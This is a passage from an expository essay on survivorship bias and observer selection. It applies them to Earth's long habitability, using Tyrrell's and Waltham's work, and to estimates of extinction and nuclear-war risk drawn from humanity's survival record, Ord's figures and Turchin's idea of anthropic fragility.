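Here f(T) is the combined effect of all the planet's feedbacks at temperature T, and φ (phi) is a slow trend such as the brightening of a star. Tyrrell chose both at random. For f, he placed between 2 and 20 evenly spaced points across the habitable range, from −10°C to 60°C, and drew a random rate of warming or cooling at each. The temperature settles at a value if the planet warms when slightly below it and cools when slightly above it, and runs away from that value if the signs are reversed.

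He also subjected each planet to random shocks, representing events such as eruptions and impacts. Over three billion years, an average planet had about 12,000 shocks of around 2 degrees, 220 of around 8 degrees, and two or three of around 32 degrees. A planet counted as a success if it stayed in the habitable range the whole time.

Tyrrell simulated each of 100,000 planets 100 times, keeping its feedbacks and slow trend the same but changing the shocks and the starting temperature. 8,710 planets stayed habitable at least once, and only one did so every time. According to the University of Southampton (2020), about 8,000 of the 8,710 stayed habitable in fewer than half of their runs, and about 4,500 in fewer than 10 of the 100.

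About 1.45 percent of the 10 million runs succeeded. Tyrrell asked how the same number of successes would have been spread among the planets if only luck mattered, and if only feedbacks mattered.

| | Luck alone | Tyrrell's simulation | Feedbacks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planets that succeed at least once | about 77,000 | 8,710 | 1,450 |
| Average successes per 100 runs on those planets | 2 | 17 | 100 |
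| Chance that a planet that succeeds once succeeds again | 1.45% | 39% | 100% |

Feedbacks and luck both mattered. A planet that had succeeded once was 27 times as likely as an average planet to succeed in another run, but it still failed the second time in 61 percent of cases. Tyrrell concluded from this that Earth's success in its only run was probably not inevitable.

The outcome was between the extremes in all 37 variations that Tyrrell tried, including stronger and weaker feedbacks, more and fewer shocks, and a general bias towards stability. David Waltham, a geophysicist at Royal Holloway, University of London, told the news magazine Eos that this result was to some extent inevitable, because Tyrrell had built both luck and stability into the model. This is a fair objection to the general conclusion, since any simulation with random shocks and imperfect feedbacks will give a mixture.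 We could learn about Earth from the proportions of luck and stability, but these changed greatly from one variation to another.

Tyrrell's results depend above all on how climate feedbacks vary among real planets. He made warming and cooling equally likely at every temperature, on the grounds that nobody knows of a general bias. But if most rocky planets with oceans have weathering like Earth's, most start with a stabilising feedback, and far more than 1.45 percent should stay habitable.

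Langbert and Apai (2026), in *Not Earth-like Yet Temperate?*, started from that assumption. They gave every simulated planet Earth's three main feedbacks, which come from ice, weathering and heat radiated to space, and added a fourth of random strength. They ran more than 20,000 simulations. In the half where the star's brightness stayed constant, over 50 percent of the planets left the range of temperature and carbon dioxide that the model can handle. Planets with no fourth feedback spent about 45 percent of the time at temperatures that some bacteria can tolerate. That share fell to about 16 percent with the strongest destabilising feedback, but only to 40 percent with the strongest stabilising one.

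Earth is close to the best position in these results, but that doesn't show it was lucky. Langbert and Apai used Earth as the template for every planet, so a planet with little added to the template would resemble Earth. They also tried feedbacks much stronger than any known here. Their results show that one strong extra feedback can make a planet with a working thermostat uninhabitable, but leave open how many planets have one.

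### Waltham's case for luck

Although Waltham doubts the simulation, he does not reject luck as an explanation. His book *Lucky Planet* argues that Earth is exceptional and that our being here to study it is the "most severe case of observational bias in the history of science", a phrase quoted in the Astrobiology Society's review. Waltham points out on his website that the temperature of tropical seas has varied by only about 1 percent on the absolute scale, or about 3 degrees, since animals became abundant. If Earth stayed habitable by luck, we would expect to find a climate this steady, since we could hardly have evolved without it, but strong feedbacks would also produce one.

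Waltham looked for evidence that feedbacks could not explain in the *Milankovitch cycles*, slow changes in the Earth's orbit and the tilt of its axis that affect the climate. Their speed depends on the Moon and the other planets, which life cannot influence. According to Overcoming Bias' *Earth Is Not Random*, Waltham compared the real solar system with similar imaginary ones in three ways, and each time the Earth's cycles were unusually slow. He put the probability of getting all three results by chance below 1 in 100,000. Slow cycles should make the climate steadier, so he inferred that observers tend to find themselves on planets with slow cycles.

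Waltham's later review, *Is Earth Special?*, was more cautious. For each of eight features, including the Sun's mass, the Moon, the oceans and plate tectonics, it examined whether the feature helps life, whether it is rare, and whether its exact value matters. None gave a convincing case for selection. The features that most clearly help life seem to be common, or nobody knows how common they are. The Moon comes closest, because only about 2 percent of the collisions that could produce a moon and leave the Earth's axis steady would produce a bigger one. But a steady axis turns out to be less important for life than most people had thought.

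Waltham warns that any planet will have a few odd features, as any pebble on a beach does. But a combination of fairly common features can be rare. If Earth needed twelve independent features that each occur on one planet in ten, only one planet in a trillion would have them all, and he estimates that the Galaxy has about 200 billion planets.

Waltham found more support in how long different features last. The Sun will allow liquid water on Earth for about 6.5 billion years in total, the Moon will keep the axis steady for about 7.5 billion, and the planet's inner heat will drive its magnetic field and plate tectonics for about 10 billion. These lifetimes depend on unrelated things, so they could have been very different. But if such lifetimes are usually much shorter than the time observers need, observers will mostly live where each lasts just long enough, and the three will be similar.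 Waltham calls this tentative support for the view that Earth is special. It is only tentative because nobody has shown that the three lifetimes are unusually long, and estimates for plate tectonics alone run from about 6 billion years to more than 10 billion.

### What the unbroken record can establish

Luck without any feedbacks is a very poor explanation. In Tyrrell's model, a planet with nothing to push its temperature back after a shock would typically end up nearly 300 degrees from where it began, given the average number of shocks. The chance that its temperature stays within a 70-degree range is less than 1 in 10³⁰, so we should not expect even one such planet to survive among the 10¹⁸ habitable Earths that Lapi and colleagues estimated. Tyrrell ran such a planet 1,000 times with milder shocks, and it became uninhabitable every time. On the quietest planets that his model allows,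 the chance of survival without feedbacks is about one in several billion. Some of those would survive in a large universe, but survivors with useful feedbacks would vastly outnumber them unless such feedbacks were also extremely rare.

Earth therefore almost certainly has stabilising feedbacks. Selection does not weaken this conclusion, because it is the reason survivors have them.

We cannot infer from the record that such feedbacks are common, for the reason Trammell gave about calm planets. Nearly all surviving planets would have them even if only one planet in a thousand did, because so few of the others would last.

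The record also doesn't show how reliable Earth's feedbacks are. A planet with a 50% chance of failing and a planet with almost no chance of failing would both leave an unbroken record if they survived, and in Tyrrell's simulation most of the survivors were the less reliable kind. Some researchers therefore suspect that the climate is more fragile than it looks.

Smaller climate changes are a better test of the weathering feedback because we would be here whether or not weathering had corrected them, just as we would be here whether or not small eruptions had occurred. The evidence is mixed. Weathering does not seem to have slowed as the Earth gradually cooled over the last 66 million years, though the feedback implies that it should have. The climate recovered after a sharp warming about 55 million years ago, but some researchers credit the burial of dead plants and plankton rather than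 the weathering of rock. *Biotic Control of Earth's Climate* (2025), which favours a version of Gaia, reports that rocks in the field can weather up to a million times more slowly than the same minerals in a laboratory. The feedback may be real, but other processes may also have helped to stabilise the climate.

### What other rocky planets would add

Wald could correct his figures because he knew how many planes had set out. Telescopes could provide a similar starting count for planets, because astronomers will choose which planets to observe without knowing whether they stayed habitable. Several groups are considering using the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a planned space telescope that will look for Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars.

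A modest sample of old rocky planets would help show whether Earth stayed habitable by luck. Suppose astronomers could tell which of 25 such planets still had oceans, and all 25 were more than three billion years old and at suitable distances from their stars. If only 1.45 percent of such planets stay habitable, as in Tyrrell's simulation, the chance of finding three or more with oceans is about 0.6 percent. If 95 percent do, as in one of the simulations by Coy and colleagues, astronomers should find about 24. Tyrrell predicts that most apparent twins of Earth will turn out to be uninhabitable.

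Astronomers could also look for the weathering feedback directly on other planets. Where it works, planets that receive less starlight should have more carbon dioxide, because weathering slows in the cold and lets the gas build up. Planets without the feedback would show no such pattern. Finding the pattern would mean that the feedback is common, which we can never learn from Earth's history.

To tell the effect of weathering from that of Gaia, astronomers would need to find planets with oceans and no life. Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues calculated what their lifeless Earth would look like from a distance. Its light shows signs of water and carbon dioxide, but not the signs of oxygen, ozone and methane found in the real Earth's light. Old planets like this would show that oceans can last without life, and the Gaian bottleneck implies that they should be rare. Astronomers would struggle to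 confirm that such a planet is lifeless, though, because Earth had microbes for more than a billion years before its air held much oxygen.

The ages of planets with life are another clue. Lenton and colleagues expect inhabited planets to be older on average if life tends to stabilise its planet than if life makes no difference, and younger if life tends to damage its planet. It is hard to know what ages to expect if life makes no difference, which depends on how long lifeless planets stay habitable.

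Jupiter's moon Europa has an ice shell that seems to break into moving plates, somewhat as the Earth's crust does. Our existence does not depend on Europa, so Waltham counts this as weak evidence that plate tectonics is not especially hard to start. The weathering feedback depends on plate tectonics to recycle its carbon.

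## What survival so far says about the long-run odds

Earth has had life for at least 3.5 billion years, our species has lasted about 200,000 years, and rival states have held nuclear weapons since 1949 without fighting a nuclear war. People cite all three records as grounds for confidence, but their lengths differ enormously and limit what we can infer from each.

If a disaster has a constant rate of μ a year, the chance of getting through t years without it is e^(−μt), the same formula that gave the limits on natural extinction. That chance falls to 5 percent when μt is about 3, so t years without the disaster rule out any rate above about 3/t at 95 percent confidence.

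| Record | Length in years | Highest yearly rate it leaves open | Chance of disaster in the next century at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth has not died out | 3.5 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 in 12 million |
| The genus *Homo* has not died out | 2 million | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| *Homo sapiens* has not died out | 200,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 1 in 670 |
| No nuclear war since a second state got the bomb | 77 | 3.9 in 100 | 98 in 100 |

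The last row starts in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, because only the United States had nuclear weapons when it bombed Japan in 1945. The limit on nuclear war is about 2,600 times looser than the limit on human extinction because it is based on a record of 77 years rather than 200,000.

The last column gives the worst case each record allows, which may be far from the truth. Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war are compatible with either a 98 percent chance of one in the next century or almost no chance. The worst case is reassuring only over periods much shorter than the record. At the highest rate a record allows, the chance of disaster reaches 5 percent after about a fifty-eighth of the record's length, which is 3,400 years for human extinction and 16 months for nuclear war.

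Estimating a risk, rather than only setting a limit on it, requires a prior. In *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg estimated the risk of nuclear war from 70 years of peace since 1945, assuming beforehand that every yearly chance of war from 0 to 100 percent was equally probable. The average estimate is about 1.4 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.07 to 4.1 percent. The same method applied to 77 years gives 1.3 percent a year and a 56 percent chance of war in the next hundred years.

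Much of that estimate comes from the prior, which, before any evidence, makes a yearly risk above 50 percent as probable as one below it. If the prior instead gives equal probability to each factor of ten between 1 in 10,000 and certainty, the same 77 years give an average risk of about 0.3 percent a year and a 19 percent chance of war in the next century. Both priors are defensible, and the record is too short to choose between them.

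### Dangers that our ancestors did not face

A long record of survival helps predict future risk only if the danger stays the same. If a bomber has survived 110 missions over a lightly defended coast, its mechanic has learned a good deal about the risk of the next flight there, but very little about the risk of a first flight to Berlin.

The limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set therefore apply only to dangers that have not grown. Some dangers are partly natural and partly human. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and respond with missiles. The impact is natural, but most of the added danger comes from people.

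Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare human dangers with natural ones using the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, his odds imply an extinction risk of at least 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times their loosest upper limit on natural risk, 1 in 14,000 a year.

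The comparison uses the worst year of the nuclear age, though. Averaged over all 77 years, and assuming no risk in the other 76, the same risk comes to about 1 in 230,000 a year. That is below all but the tightest of the upper limits on natural risk, but the true natural risk may be far below those limits. The crisis therefore gives some support to the view that human dangers now exceed natural ones, but less than the single-year figure suggests.

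For dangers that began within living memory, we have no long record that could reassure us or be distorted by the anthropic shadow. Any estimate of their probability has to rely mainly on judgement.

### Ord's estimates

In the best-known set of judgements, Ord's *The Precipice* estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each of several sources in the next hundred years, and put the total at 1 in 6. It put the chance from all natural dangers together at about 1 in 10,000, or one in a million a year, which is close to the tightest limit from the age of the genus *Homo*.

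For each risk estimate, we can calculate how long humanity would have to survive before we could reject that estimate at 95 percent confidence.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next century | Survival needed to count against it |
|---|---|---|
| All natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 | 3 million years |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 300,000 years |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 300,000 years |
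| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 8,800 years |
| Artificial intelligence that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 | 2,800 years |
| All sources | 1 in 6 | 1,600 years |

No record of the modern age is nearly this long. If humanity had faced a risk of 1 in 6 per century since 1949, it would still have had an 87 percent chance of reaching 2026. Someone who thinks 1 in 6 is far too high needs an argument other than our survival so far.

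Nobody can rerun the century, so the figures do not describe how often anything happens. In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), the statistician Steven Stern considers what such a number can mean for an event that cannot repeat. The usual answer is that it measures confidence, and a person who gives it should be willing to bet accordingly. Ord did not claim precision, and warned that his numbers are meant to show "the right order of magnitude", as quoted in the online discussion *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

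In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed how the risks had changed. He gave no new figures because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much. He thought that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and artificial intelligence, but no clear direction.

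He lowered his estimate of the climate risk for two reasons. Countries had cut their emissions enough to avoid the worst of the standard scenarios, which reduced the danger itself. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5 degrees to 2.5–4 degrees. The narrower range removed some of the worst possibilities from the estimate, though it did not make the planet any safer.

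On nuclear war, Ord cited the Russian invasion of Ukraine, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian weapons, which was due to expire in 2026, and the withdrawal of a foundation that had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on arms reduction. He had kept his original figure low because he knew of no established way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction, but larger arsenals might weaken that reason.

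### Whether nuclear war would hide itself

A nuclear war would probably leave survivors. If the superpowers had fought one in 1962 or 1983, some survivors or their children would be alive today and know about it. So the absence of such a war from our past is better evidence of low risk than the absence of a catastrophe that nobody could survive.

Sandberg nevertheless thinks that selection may lead us to underestimate the danger. In his model, international tension moves at random between complete peace and serious crisis, with each step equally likely to be up or down. One step above a serious crisis is a war that leaves no observers. A historian in a surviving world finds that every serious crisis ended with a step back towards peace, although half of all such crises lead to war. Sandberg found that the distortion is strong when most simulated worlds are soon destroyed, and disappears when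 the risk of extinction is small. It is also weaker for recent events than for distant ones.

He adds that the general picture still holds if war leaves some observers, as long as it leaves far fewer. We can check how few by comparing two hypotheses, a yearly chance of nuclear war of 0.1 percent and one of 2 percent. The chance of 77 years without war is 93 percent on the first and 21 percent on the second, so peace favours the lower risk by 4.4 to 1. Now suppose there are many worlds like ours, and we reason as if we were drawn at random from everyone alive in them today.

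| Share of today's population that would be missing after a war | Odds for the lower risk |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 to 1 |
| 10 percent | 4.1 to 1 |
| Half | 2.8 to 1 |
| 95 percent | 1.2 to 1 |
| Everyone | 1 to 1 |

Selection would take away much of the evidence only if a war killed most of humanity and kept its numbers down for decades. Even then, the effect depends on the self-sampling assumption and on the existence of many such worlds. With only one world, or under the self-indication assumption, the odds are 4.4 to 1 in every row.

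In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) gets a stronger effect by counting only "qualified observers", people able to think about problems like this one. In his view, they first appeared in about the 1970s, and a nuclear war would nearly eliminate them by destroying the big university centres. He compares the hypotheses that such a war happens about every 10, 100 or 1,000 years, and concludes that our position about 75 years into the nuclear age favours the 100-year hypothesis.

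The chance of 75 years without nuclear war is 0.06 percent if wars come every 10 years on average, 47 percent if they come every 100 and 93 percent if they come every 1,000. Peace alone therefore favours the 1,000-year interval over the 100-year one by 2 to 1. Turchin gets the opposite result because, if the nuclear age usually lasted 1,000 years, we would be surprisingly early in it. This favours the 100-year interval by 10 to 1, and combining the two ratios gives 5 to 1 in its favour. His reasoning is the doomsday argument on a smaller scale, and it depends in the same way on the choice of reference class.

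### How to count a near miss

No nuclear war has happened, but the world has come close several times. Sandberg's list of close calls includes a US training tape that someone mistakenly loaded into the early warning computers in November 1979. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov broke protocol and kept a false alarm from escalating. In January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket set off an alert that reached President Yeltsin. During the Cuban crisis, a Soviet submarine commander nearly launched nuclear weapons before his second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him not to. A bear set off a false alarm that almost sent up nuclear-armed fighters in Wisconsin.

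We can read such a list in two ways. It may show that war nearly happened again and again, or it may show that the safeguards worked every time. To weigh the two, it helps to split the yearly rate of war into two factors:

rate of war = close calls per year × chance that a close call becomes a war

Turchin counts about 15 publicly accepted close calls, or about one every five years. None of them led to war. By the same reasoning as before, 15 safe outcomes rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a chance of war above 18 percent per close call. Multiplying this limit by the yearly rate of close calls gives a limit of 3.5 percent a year, almost the same as the 3.9 percent from counting years alone.

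If historians found another 135 incidents, close calls would turn out to be ten times as frequent, but each would look about a tenth as likely to end in war, and the limit would be 3.9 percent. So a longer list does not by itself mean that nuclear war is more likely.

We can learn more from the list if we can independently estimate how dangerous each incident was. Turchin borrows a ratio from safety studies of technical systems, where there are roughly 50 to 100 near misses for every accident. At 100 to 1, one near miss every five years implies one nuclear war every 500 years. If only half the incidents are public and the ratio is 50 to 1, the interval falls to 125 years. These are yearly risks of 0.2 and 0.8 percent, well within Sandberg's range. But the ratio comes from settings with enough accidents to count, and nobody knows whether it applies to decisions by presidents and submarine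 crews.

The other way is to judge each incident from its details, as Kennedy did. If each of the 15 incidents had a one in four chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would be about 1.3 percent. At 2 percent per incident, it would be 74 percent. Survival is therefore about 55 times as likely under the lower estimate, and a person who began with no strong preference between the two should conclude that the incidents were less dangerous than they look in hindsight. Observer selection is not a good reason to reject this conclusion, since some people would have survived most such wars. The peaceful end of the Cuban crisis alone hardly counts against Kennedy's estimate, because if the chance of war was one in three, peace was still twice as likely as war.

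Averages over the whole period also hide changes. The Soviet Union no longer exists, several more countries have nuclear weapons, and the warning systems of 1979 have long been out of use, so a run of alarms in the early 1980s is weak evidence about the 2030s.

### Secrecy is a different filter

Governments have reasons to hide their mistakes, and Turchin notes that nuclear incidents stay secret for a long time. He thinks the true number could be several times the public one. Some dangerous moments may also have gone unnoticed. These gaps in the record are a selection effect but not survivorship bias. They exist because someone classified the files or never wrote a report, not because a nuclear war killed the people who would have counted the incidents.

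Secrecy, unlike observer selection, can be reversed. Archives open, officers publish memoirs, and historians can compare the files of both sides. No such evidence will ever reveal a catastrophe that left no observers. Secrecy can also produce a pattern that looks like the anthropic shadow. Files from the 1960s have had longer to come out than files from the 2010s, so the public list may include fewer recent incidents even if the rate of incidents has not changed. A decline with this cause would not be evidence of growing safety or of observer selection.

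Some errors may make the list too long. A retired officer's story may grow more dramatic with retelling, and Sandberg includes one incident, an accidental launch order to American missile crews on the Japanese island of Okinawa, only as a possibility. Errors in either direction don't affect the limit of 3.9 percent, which depends on there having been no nuclear war, and no government could keep a nuclear war secret.

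### The idea of anthropic fragility

Turchin argues that a lucky past sometimes affects future risk, whereas the constant-rate model assumes that the risk each year is the same regardless of what came before. A bomber that every shell has missed is as sound as a new one, but one still flying after many hits may break up in a sharp turn, and its crew may not know which manoeuvre would be fatal. He calls the second situation *anthropic fragility*. If Earth has survived by luck, it may now be easier to push into disaster than its history suggests.

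Turchin begins with an imaginary natural nuclear reactor in Earth's core that has an even chance of exploding, and sterilising the planet, in any 100 million years. Earth has lasted 4.5 billion years, or 45 such periods, and the chance of surviving them all was about 1 in 35 trillion. Yet it can still expect to last about another 100 million years. If the chance were even every 10 million years, survival until now would have been far less likely, but Earth would still probably have millions of years left. Turchin concludes that hidden natural disasters are no great threat while people leave them alone. He thinks the danger comes from disturbing something that is already close to failure, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon. In his example, a nuclear-powered probe that melts its way down to the core could set off the reactor.

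Turchin sets five conditions for fragility:

1. A disaster was very likely, and only luck has prevented it so far.
2. Its probability depends on something that builds up, like the pressure in the balloon.
3. There is a threshold beyond which the disaster will happen, or becomes much more likely.
4. Human actions can push the planet towards that threshold, or do something to it that has never happened before.
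5. Nobody knows where the threshold is.

Asteroids fail the fourth condition, because nothing we do makes a large impact more likely, unless we steer an asteroid towards us. Turchin thinks that particle colliders, and perhaps very deep drilling, might meet all five conditions. His main candidate is the climate.

### Where the factor of ten comes from

Some climate simulations of water-covered planets have a second stable state, a *moist greenhouse* averaging about 57°C, compared with about 15°C on Earth today. Turchin assumes that this state would kill nearly everyone. It is roughly 45 degrees warmer than the present climate, and Earth has been about 15 degrees warmer than now without entering it, so he infers that a naive reader of the record would place the threshold between 15 and 45 degrees of warming. He then divides by ten to allow for fragility and gets 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, which the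 world could reach this century.

The factor of ten comes from a story about an old man who lives alone on an island and doesn't know how long people live. He is 90, and people die at 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 years. If he assumes he is halfway through his life, he will expect to live 90 more years, but Turchin calculates that he has an even chance of living about three and a half more. If he could once survive a jump from four metres, a fall of 40 centimetres might now kill him. Turchin treats resilience as proportional to the time left and, rounding heavily, applies the same tenfold loss to the planet.

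Several steps here are weak. In the story, the man learns about aging by watching animals, and he is already past the average age of death. We have no such evidence that Earth's climate is overdue for collapse. There is also no physical reason for a shorter expected future to lower a temperature threshold in the same proportion. Turchin himself calls the rule an oversimplification.

The warm periods in Earth's past also limit what luck can explain. If disaster were certain beyond a fixed threshold of 10 degrees of warming, Earth would not have survived being 15 degrees warmer. Luck matters only if crossing the threshold brings a chance of disaster rather than certainty, or if the threshold has moved since. Turchin suggests both. He says the sharp warming 55 million years ago might have had a 99 percent chance of becoming runaway warming, and we would see only the outcome in which it did not.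 He also points out that the Sun is brighter now, that by some estimates ten times as much frozen methane lies under the sea floor, and that people are warming the planet unusually fast.

The second set of reasons is stronger and doesn't depend on survivorship. If conditions have changed, the old record is a poor guide to the risk, just as 110 missions over a quiet coast are a poor guide to the danger of flying over Berlin. The estimate then has to come from climate physics. Published calculations that Turchin cites put the carbon dioxide level needed for a moist or runaway greenhouse between about 3,400 and 30,000 parts per million. In the highest scenario of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the level reaches about 1,000 by 2100, and Ord considers the world to be well below that path. Turchin accepts these models as the best available, but objects that scientists tune them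 to a climate that has always been survivable. His objection justifies some caution about extremes, but not a specific tenfold adjustment.

### Without the shadow

Turchin's first condition assumes a strong anthropic shadow. If Thomas is right, our long survival is good evidence that sterilising disasters were never very likely, so we should doubt that luck has kept us alive. We could still live in a fragile world, but we would need some independent reason to think so.

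Turchin offers such a reason in his reply to people who say that observers should expect to find themselves on safe planets. Suppose that 10,000 planets each have a 1 percent chance of surviving and only 10 are certain to survive. About 100 of the risky planets last, along with all 10 safe ones, so a survivor is ten times as likely to be on a lucky planet as on a safe one. The arithmetic is right and doesn't depend on an anthropic shadow. Survival is still evidence of safety, since a safe planet is 100 times as likely to last as a risky one, but risky planets were 1,000 times as common to begin with. The conclusion depends on that starting ratio, which nobody knows.

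To estimate the ratio, Turchin uses Tyrrell's simulated planets. By his reading, the typical planet that stayed habitable had done so in about 10 percent of its runs, which would give Earth a little over a billion more years. But this gives a planet that succeeded once the same weight as one that succeeded 90 times, although a randomly chosen surviving run is much more likely to come from the second. In Tyrrell's results, a planet that has survived once has a 39 percent chance of doing so again. By Turchin's method, that would mean about 2.8 billion more years if the Sun were not going to make Earth uninhabitable sooner. Tyrrell also drew the feedbacks at random, so the 39 percent reflects his assumptions more than it describes real planets.

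The strongest version of Turchin's claim can already be tested. He calculates that if the odds against Earth's survival had been 10¹⁰⁰ to 1, about half a degree of warming would be enough to start a runaway, and we would be past the point of no return. The world passed half a degree decades ago, and runaway warming has not begun. He allows that it might take centuries to develop, so the test is not decisive. But people were alive to make the prediction before seeing the result, so the usual reason for discounting survival as evidence does not apply.
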